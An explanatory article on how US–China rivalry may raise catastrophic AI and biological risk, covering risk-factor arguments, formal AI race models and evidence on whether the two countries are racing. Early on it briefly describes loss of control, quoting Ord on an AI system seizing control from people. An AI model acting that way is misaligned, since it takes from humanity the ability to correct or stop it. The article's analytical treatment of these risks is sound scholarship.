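# Great-power rivalry and AI risk: how US–China competition, proxy wars and brinkmanship affect catastrophic AI and biological risk

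## The rivalry, the risks and the argument that connects them

Some researchers argue that rivalry between great powers raises the chance of a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI) or an engineered disease. States that fear each other build dangerous technology faster and with less care. They have more crises, take sides in other countries' wars, hide weapons programmes and turn down agreements that would make everyone safer. A few writers go further and conclude that the world can avoid disaster only if the United States and China at least partly reconcile.

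A *great power* is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a study for philanthropic donors, applies this definition to the United States and China, and potentially to India and Russia. *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) instead uses the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Britain and France but not India. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, but Russia also matters because it has nuclear weapons and backs other states' wars.

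In a *proxy war*, a great power arms, funds or advises one side against a rival, or against a side the rival supports, without openly fighting the rival. The great power is the *patron* and the side it helps is the *client*. In Syria's civil war, for instance, Russia backed the government while the United States armed some of the rebels.

*Brinkmanship* means pressing a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The usual example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev both chose to run risks but also faced at least one that neither had chosen. On 27 October, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane on a routine Arctic mission got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet jets took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before they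 met, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

A *security dilemma* exists when one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in nuclear missiles and expanded their own programme to catch up, though the United States was already in the lead. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* uses this imaginary "missile gap" to explain how a state can be driven into a dangerous build-up merely by believing it is behind.

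A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently damages its prospects, such as a nuclear war followed by worldwide famine. This is a high bar, since even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the people then alive. A *risk factor* raises the chance of several catastrophes without being one itself. Tse compares great-power conflict to smoking, which is not a disease but makes several deadly diseases more likely. He thinks great-power conflict similarly raises the chance of nuclear war, AI disasters and much else.

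### The catastrophes in question

An AI catastrophe could take at least three forms. The first is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. This could happen suddenly or gradually. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calls an AI system seizing control the most plausible danger, but also describes people gradually handing over more and more power. The second is misuse, in which a government or a small group uses AI to do deliberate harm that it could not have done alone. The third is AI-assisted war, in which AI makes fighting faster, deadlier or harder to stop. An AI system that could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons would be destabilising even if nobody used it, because the rival would have reason to fire first.

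A biological catastrophe here means a pandemic, most likely an engineered one, on a scale that threatens civilisation. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord distinguished three sources of this risk. The first is research in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or more lethal in order to study them, since such a pathogen could escape. Ord thinks this accounts for little of the risk because the strains stay fairly close to natural ones. He worries more about the second source, military programmes, because they set out to make diseases much worse. The third is terrorists or cults, who might want to kill everyone but have far fewer resources than an army. AI could narrow that gap by supplying expertise, which is one reason writers on the subject treat the AI and biological dangers together.

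### The argument in six steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. *Rivalry speeds up dangerous technology and cuts into safety.* A state that expects a war spends more on new weapons and accepts more risk to get them first. Tse's historical case is India, which developed nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China. He fears that the same pressure would lead AI developers to trade away safety research.
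2. *Rivalry makes crises and preventive attacks likelier.* A preventive attack is one that a state launches now because it expects to be weaker later. Leaders who believe that a rival is about to gain a commanding lead in AI may, as 80,000 Hours argues, prefer to strike before it does.
3. *Proxy wars spread weapons and harden hostility.* Great powers can mediate in regional wars or prolong them. Dani Nedal, who teaches nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University, expects more prolonging as competition intensifies. He adds that outside intervention has tended to make wars longer and bloodier, and that a war between clients can grow into a war between patrons.
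4. *Rivalry revives biological weapons programmes and blocks attribution*, which means establishing who caused an attack or an outbreak. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, in 1972 and went on developing them for decades. When an outbreak of unknown origin strikes one of two hostile states, neither is likely to trust the other's account of it.
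5. *Rivalry prevents the cooperation that would contain the other dangers.* In 2022 China walked out of climate talks with the United States over American conduct towards Taiwan. In the same year, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian delegates reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.
6. *So some reconciliation between the great powers is necessary to prevent catastrophe.*

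The first five steps are supposed to form a loop. According to the *Harvard International Review* article, an arms race prevents agreements, the lack of agreements breeds paranoia, and paranoia speeds up the race. Nedal offers an explanation for why agreements fail. When each of two states fears that the other might one day use any advantage against it, and that it could never recover, each cares less about what it gains from a deal than about whether the other gains more. Deals that would benefit both then fall through. Nedal also points out that urging leaders to think further ahead may backfire by making them less cooperative, because the further ahead they look, the more chances they can imagine for the rival to exploit its gains.

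Little of this depends on the great powers fighting. Founders Pledge traced five routes from great-power tension to global catastrophe: the failure of cooperation against other threats, technological disaster, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster. The first two can happen "without a single missile being launched", and Founders Pledge's model assigned most of the risk to failed cooperation and to new technologies such as advanced AI. That ranking is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because the model's inputs were the researchers' own subjective estimates.

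### Where the argument came from

Most of these ideas developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Tse gave his talk at one of its conferences in London in 2018. Two years later, Ord used great-power war as a leading example of a risk factor in his book *The Precipice*. He explained in a question-and-answer session that the notion came from research on the global burden of disease. Researchers in that field sort ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear without something that contributes to several of those causes, such as smoking. Ord asked how much existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin, would disappear this century if great-power war were impossible. His rough guess was a tenth of the total.

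Ord cautioned that risk factors overlap, so removing one changes how much good it does to remove the next, and the shares of risk attributed to them need not add up to 100%. He also called the concept dangerous because, once indirect causes count, almost any worthy activity can pass for work on preventing extinction, and people may drift away from the specific, neglected problems where they could do the most good.

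William MacAskill, another philosopher in the movement, made a bolder claim in 2022, that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with "a hot or cold war between great powers". Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, published jointly with a Canadian think tank, examines that claim. It treats technological competition as a "root driver" of catastrophic risk and investigates seven effects, grouped under war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. Its conclusion is more cautious than MacAskill's. More intense competition seems likely to raise the risk along most of these pathways, but the size of the effects is very uncertain, and so is the direction of some of them. For example, a state that feels threatened may also pay for vaccines, disease detection and better security for its own weapons, and some of that spending would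 make everyone safer.

Tse, Ord and Founders Pledge were all arguing for reducing a danger. The sixth step appears outright in *USA/China Reconciliation a Necessity Because of AI/Tech Acceleration* (bhrdwj, 2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 April 2025. Its author proposed great-power reconciliation as a key cause for 2025 to 2030 and supported the proposal with a poll of six language models. Each model was given the same summary of the argument and asked how likely it is that reconciliation is truly necessary to prevent a large AI-biological catastrophe in the next few decades, and how likely it is that a path to reconciliation is politically viable. The answers ranged from 75% to 85% on necessity and from 10% to 30% on viability, and the author presented them as a consensus.

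The models' figures are not evidence for the claim. The prompt argued for necessity in some detail, asserting that technical safeguards and international norms cannot suffice while the powers compete, and included no counterarguments. It did tell the models to step back and judge critically, but it gave them only one side of the argument. The author refined the wording through repeated trials on Gemini, one of the six models, then ran the final version once on each. A single run doesn't show how much the figures would change if the prompt were reworded or argued the opposite. The six models' answers are also not independent, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Three of them (Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5-Max) returned the same two figures, 75% and 30%, which looks more like a shared tendency in answering such questions than three separate assessments.

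ChatGPT 4.5 gave 80% for necessity and 25% for viability. If the second number is read as the chance that reconciliation happens, and the two are treated as independent, they imply at least a 60% chance (0.80 × 0.75) of a large AI-biological catastrophe within a few decades. The post does not state this implication or contain an argument for it, and anyone who cites the poll should be ready to defend it.

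Forum readers downvoted the post. One of them, Michael Dickens, objected that posting AI answers was not useful and that he could not tell what the author believed. The author accepted the criticism and agreed that any poll of AI systems needs thorough adversarial checking before anyone relies on it. The argument may still be right, but the poll adds no support for it.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

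This literature conflates two claims. The weak claim is that rivalry makes catastrophe more likely, and the strong claim is that catastrophe cannot be avoided without reconciliation. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe over some period were 3% with rivalry and 2% without it, the weak claim would be true and important, since rivalry would account for a third of the risk. The strong claim would be false, because the world would most likely avoid catastrophe even if the rivalry continued.

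The weak claim has respectable support. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) set the Doomsday Clock, the magazine's symbolic measure of global danger, closer to midnight than ever before. Part of its reasoning was that great-power competition undermines cooperation against nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology and the potential threat of AI. Critics of the current preoccupation with rivalry do not usually deny this. Brookings (2025), for example, accepts that the United States has reason to strengthen deterrence against China and Russia, but argues that a fixation on great-power war obscures other existential threats, including AI. That is a fair criticism of where attention goes, but it does not contradict the weak claim.

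The strong claim follows from the weak one only with an extra premise, that nothing short of reconciliation would be enough. Evidence for the first five steps, however good, does not establish that premise. Smoking causes a great deal of lung cancer, for example, but screening and surgery still save some smokers. Defending the strong claim would require showing that safety research, defences against disease, domestic regulation and limited agreements between rivals would fail, even in combination, for as long as the rivalry lasts.

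The title of the April 2025 post makes a strong claim about "reconciliation", but the question put to the models concerned something closer to an arms control agreement. Reconciliation ordinarily means a lasting change in which two states stop treating each other as likely enemies. That goes well beyond *détente*, an easing of tension between states that remain rivals. The prompt asked only for "minimal alignment" on a few red lines concerning AI and biological weapons, which two states could agree to while remaining hostile. Claude made a similar distinction in the poll, answering that cooperation in a single domain might be feasible where a broader reconciliation was not.

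Other writers who call cooperation necessary also tend to mean cooperation between rivals rather than reconciliation. Thomas Friedman wrote in his *New York Times* column *The one danger that should unite the US and China* that AI will leave the two countries "no choice" but to cooperate more deeply than they ever have, while still competing fiercely for dominance. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an essay from the Asia Research Institute at the National University of Singapore, calls for enough convergence to secure "minimum safeguards" against the worst dangers of advanced AI. Both could be right about the need for agreement even if the rivalry never ends. Anyone making the strong claim, that the two countries must reconcile, has to show that rivals either can't reach such agreements or would reach only ones too weak to hold.

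## How a race between two states reduces safety

Economists and game theorists have built formal models of the argument's first step, that rivalry speeds up dangerous technology and reduces safety. In a typical model, a few players want to reach powerful AI first, going faster makes a disaster more likely, and each player does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do. The models show which conditions make a race dangerous, and whether the danger can disappear while the players are still rivals. They can't show how likely a disaster really is, because the modellers choose the numbers.

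Most of these papers describe races between companies. Some suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China, though that assumes the two countries are racing.

### Two racers who know each other's strength

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that later papers often return to. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the higher score builds AI first, which ends the race. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

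A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 1 − *e* if the other team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much worse a team considers its rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a safe victory for the rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to the rival's safe victory.

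Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader picks some safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by dropping precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. It can compare two payoffs:

- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and that is also its payoff.

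Overtaking pays when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Any more caution and the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to get past. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Follower's payoff, staying behind or overtaking | Chance of disaster |
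|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

A lead of 0.2 here equals a fifth of what a team would gain by abandoning all precautions. Nobody knows how to measure that for a real country, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

A longer lead and lower enmity both increase safety, and only the ratio between them matters. At *e* = 1, doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, and so does halving enmity while keeping the lead at 0.2. This supports the claim that rivalry makes catastrophe more likely, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that only reconciliation can prevent it. With a lead of 0.2, the danger in the table reaches zero at *e* = 0.2, when each team still minds losing. How far enmity has to fall depends on the lead, and if the teams are exactly level, any enmity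 reduces safety to zero.

The lesson about longer leads is awkward as policy advice, because each side can take it as a reason to pull further ahead. It also may not always hold. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind may use it anyway, and the shared risk can then fall if the laggard catches up. That can't happen in Armstrong's model, because the race ends once the winner builds its AI.

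### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

One might expect racers to hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, argues that they would not. He considers two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work that people can. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, the system works safely with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two positions are worth:

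- moving first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- moving second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe also harms the second mover, so the same term appears in both lines and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving π*V* − *I*. A state therefore prefers to move first whenever its chance of success times the value of the prize exceeds the cost of deployment, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, the cost 10, the chance of success one half and the loss from a catastrophe 300. Moving first is worth 50 − 150 − 10 = −110 and moving second is worth −150, so moving first is better by 40. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the values become −460 and −500, which still differ by 40. Tan calls the range in which a state would deploy despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". In this example, it covers every prize worth between 20 and 320 when the catastrophe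 is a loss of 300, and between 20 and 1,020 when it is a loss of 1,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region because a state would expect to lose by deploying for more values of the prize, while the advantage of moving first stays the same for each value.

The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan's second mover faces the full catastrophe because the rival deploys anyway, and no more safely. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to continue. If the second mover's payoff in the example were 0 instead of −150, no state would choose to move first and get −110. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which states choose whether to race before the race has begun, and mutual restraint can hold once the expected loss from an AI catastrophe exceeds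 the advantage of being first. His own result therefore applies to the last moments of a race between states that no longer expect each other to show restraint, and it can't show that they were right to give up on it.

If each state thinks it is the more careful one, the risk of catastrophe re-enters the calculation as a reason to race. A state that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40% will think that moving first cuts the risk for everyone. This adds 30 to the case for moving first when *D* is 300, and 100 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It gives the people most worried about AI the strongest reason to hurry. Both states can think they are the more careful one, though at most one of them is right.

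*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The model allows more restraint than Tan's, because a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

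### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons a racer has to hurry. Gan models three AI labs going through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when AI outdoes human scientists in every field. Racing at full speed, the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrative. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%, take 69 months, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

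Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the danger per month added up over the whole period.

1. Under the common rule, the only cost of a month's delay is having to wait for the payoff. A reduction of 0.25% is enough.
2. A lab acting alone counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, but bears the whole cost of waiting. It needs three times as much, 0.75%. The extra 0.5 points are what Gan calls the hazard externality.
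3. The lab also loses ground in the contest for commercial leadership. This adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3%.

On these numbers, the prize accounts for about nine-tenths of the pressure, but Gan did not measure the 7.5. He assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, then calculated how much the prize would have to be worth to make them do so.

The prize's share of the resulting risk is even less clear, because the contest for it and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders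 is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average drops to 44%, and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does. The safest reading is that both matter and that the race would not be this fast without both.

One lab's restraint does little to reduce the risk in this model. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Restraint is a little more promising when only two labs are racing. Gan derives a condition under which rivals slow when one lab holds back slightly, and with two labs of equal standing the condition holds whatever the prize.

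### When high risk stops a race

In Tan's model, a bigger catastrophe does not make anyone hold back, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives conditions under which danger does make selfish competitors hold back. In its model, two firms can change how fast they advance at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can rise as that firm gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety research does.

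What happens depends on the rate of disaster that a race would bring, expressed as the constant rate that would cost the firms as much, and compared with two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is stable. The extra growth that two racing firms enjoy outweighs the danger.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
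- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, since the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose a race would bring disasters at a rate of 0.9, between the two. Measured against current profits, two level firms get 0.40 each if both pace and 0.345 each if both race, so each prefers that both pace. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival is determined to race gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing. It therefore has no reason to slow down first unless it expects its rival to follow.

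Restraint can achieve more in this model than in Tan's, where the second mover cannot prevent anything by waiting. Here only the most advanced firm creates the danger, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer at once, and its rival can see this and respond. In the middle range, the firms' interests already favour pacing, and they race only because of what each expects the other to do. An agreement could change those expectations without making the firms any friendlier. In the lowest range, no promise to pace for ever would hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

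All this assumes that the players know how dangerous racing is and agree about it, but two governments might not. If one thinks the rate of disaster is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 1.2, the first will think racing is worthwhile.

### Why more information helps in one model and hurts in another

AI companies usually have stronger models in-house than they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh also model the effect of this secrecy. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, it can race and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. Suppose that in the middle-range example the disaster rate now stays at 0.9 however far above the safety level a firm goes, and that a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. With a lag of 0.3, their formula gives secret racing a value of 0.38, less than the 0.40 from pacing, so neither firm cheats. With a lag of 1, cheating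 is worth 0.41, so firms no longer pace themselves. The break-even lag is about 0.6. They suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten the lag.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger usually rises as the teams know more about capabilities. Take two teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities could be anything between 0 and 2. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close, and a small cut in safety seldom decides who wins. Teams that know they are nearly level keep cutting safety. The authors note an exception when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are between 0 and 0.5. The risk is then 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both,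 though it is still lowest, at 50%, if neither knows any.

The two results differ mainly because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can change speed, so they can see whether the rival is keeping to the pace, and the threat of a renewed race deters cheating. There must also be time to carry out that threat. Armstrong's race ends with one winner, while the firms in the newer model keep earning profits as long as there is no disaster.

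In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh note that a static model like Armstrong's leaves out what each side observes and when. In their own model, a firm that stops can't resume. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and then disaster is certain. But faster monitoring doesn't always help. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster monitoring can tempt both to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Monitoring has to become faster still before stopping early is stable again.

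Other models that treat states as the players also give mixed results. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states that learn about each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, but cut safety if they are close. Overall, they find that risk is usually lower when information about capabilities is public than when it is private. Tan expects monitoring to ease a race while the rival is far from deployment, but to intensify it when deployment is near. It would help if rivals could prove that they were holding back without revealing their progress, but an inspector who can see that a project is paused can probably also see how advanced it is.

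In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers to race each other and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also added to the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or drawing. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

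The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the baseline case of the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead also seemed to take fewer risks, but that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The findings fit the idea that seeing a rival act unsafely makes people do the same, but they need repeating because the researchers turned to these patterns only after their planned tests had failed.

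### How well the assumptions hold

Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, and Armstrong assumes a single winner. The pressure to race falls quickly if the loser can more easily share the prize or catch up. In the example with a prize of 100, the temptation to move first disappears once the second mover can count on 40% of it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and in Gan's calculations, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what a winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

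A promise to share the prize would be hard to believe, though, because no one could force the winner to keep it if the winner came to dominate everyone else, as Tan assumes.

The trade-off between speed and safety is also not fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. With few competitors, the extra resources can make development safer as well as faster. In Gan's model, making the labs safer encourages them to speed up. If every lab must raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American AI and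 chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so he expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

A more basic objection is that accidents hurt the developer too. Customers avoid a product that fails, courts award damages, and a general has little use for a weapon he can't control. Competition can then raise spending on safety, because rivals compete partly on reliability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review of the economics of accidents by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, partly supports this. It finds that market forces add to the effect of legal liability when the risks are small or when the product harms the people who buy it. Market forces and liability do less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders, because the victims aren't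 customers who can go elsewhere, and damages beyond what a company owns don't deter it.

That seems right to me for ordinary failures, so better everyday reliability is weak evidence of care about the worst outcomes.

The race models partly account for this objection, because in all of them a disaster hurts the developer who causes it. Racers still cut safety when they think losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster, or that the rival would cause the same disaster. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and people still often chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90%.

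Finally, countries are not single players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between two main actors, the United States and China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A government may count its citizens' deaths, while a company counts only its lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain among players who cared about such wider losses. But a government that wants to slow down must also restrain companies that are racing each other. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, so treating each country as one player may understate the danger if neither government controls its labs.

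## Whether the United States and China are in a race

The race models are built on the assumption that the players are racing, so anyone who applies them to the United States and China should first check that the two countries are. They are in a race, in the sense that matters for safety, only if each goes faster or takes more risk because of the other, and would slow down if it were sure that the other had stopped. Both spend heavily on AI and would like to be ahead, but this doesn't show that they are racing, because most competition between large economies is like that. A company that builds data centres because customers will pay for them isn't racing China, even if its chief executive says in Washington that it is.

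A race can also be one-sided. During the imaginary missile gap, the United States raced against the Soviet Union, which was actually behind. If only one country is racing today, it might lose less by slowing down than its leaders think.

### What American leaders say and do

American officials talk as if there were a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

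On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reported Washington's response a day later. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump conceded that some regulation was needed, but Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, note that he offered no specifics and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

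Trump kept to this position when Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited the White House on 24 September. The two agreed to set up a system to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). About a week later, while announcing the voluntary accord with six American companies, he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

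This is good evidence that fear of China makes American leaders unwilling to slow down. It is weaker evidence that China speeds up American AI, because companies set most of the pace and they also compete with each other. In Gan's model, for example, three labs race at full speed even though the model includes no foreign country.

The US government's actions also fit the idea of a race less consistently than its language does. When Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they wanted to slow down, Trump's adviser David Sacks told them to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He may have doubted that they meant it, but officials who believed that national survival depended on speed would hardly have told the country's leading labs that they were free to slow down. In June 2026 Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30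 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated this as a sharp change of direction. The administration has also repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if it believes the two countries are in a race.

### What China seems to want

China's official AI plans are ambitious, but they mostly concern industry and everyday use rather than *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets, such as more than 90% take-up of AI devices and software agents by 2030.

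Beijing also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to file its algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. Much of this regulation is about political control of what the models produce, so it reveals little about whether Beijing fears losing control of AI. But China has still imposed hurdles on its AI companies while trailing the United States, which Johnson says America can't risk doing while leading.

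Some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years. By comparison, Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone, most of it for AI.

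Xi sounded cautious in Washington, where he said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as some openness to setting limits. But he risked little by saying so, because limits would hold back the leading country more than the one behind.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) makes the fullest argument that China is not racing. It concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to get there first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China's enthusiasm for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, also suggests that it isn't racing. Beijing is using open-source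 AI to court the rest of the world, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would probably keep its best models to itself, although giving models away is also a sensible tactic for whoever is second.

Rendall and colleagues judge only what China does in public. Its public actions could look much the same if it had a secret programme, at least until the programme needed more chips and electricity than anyone could hide.

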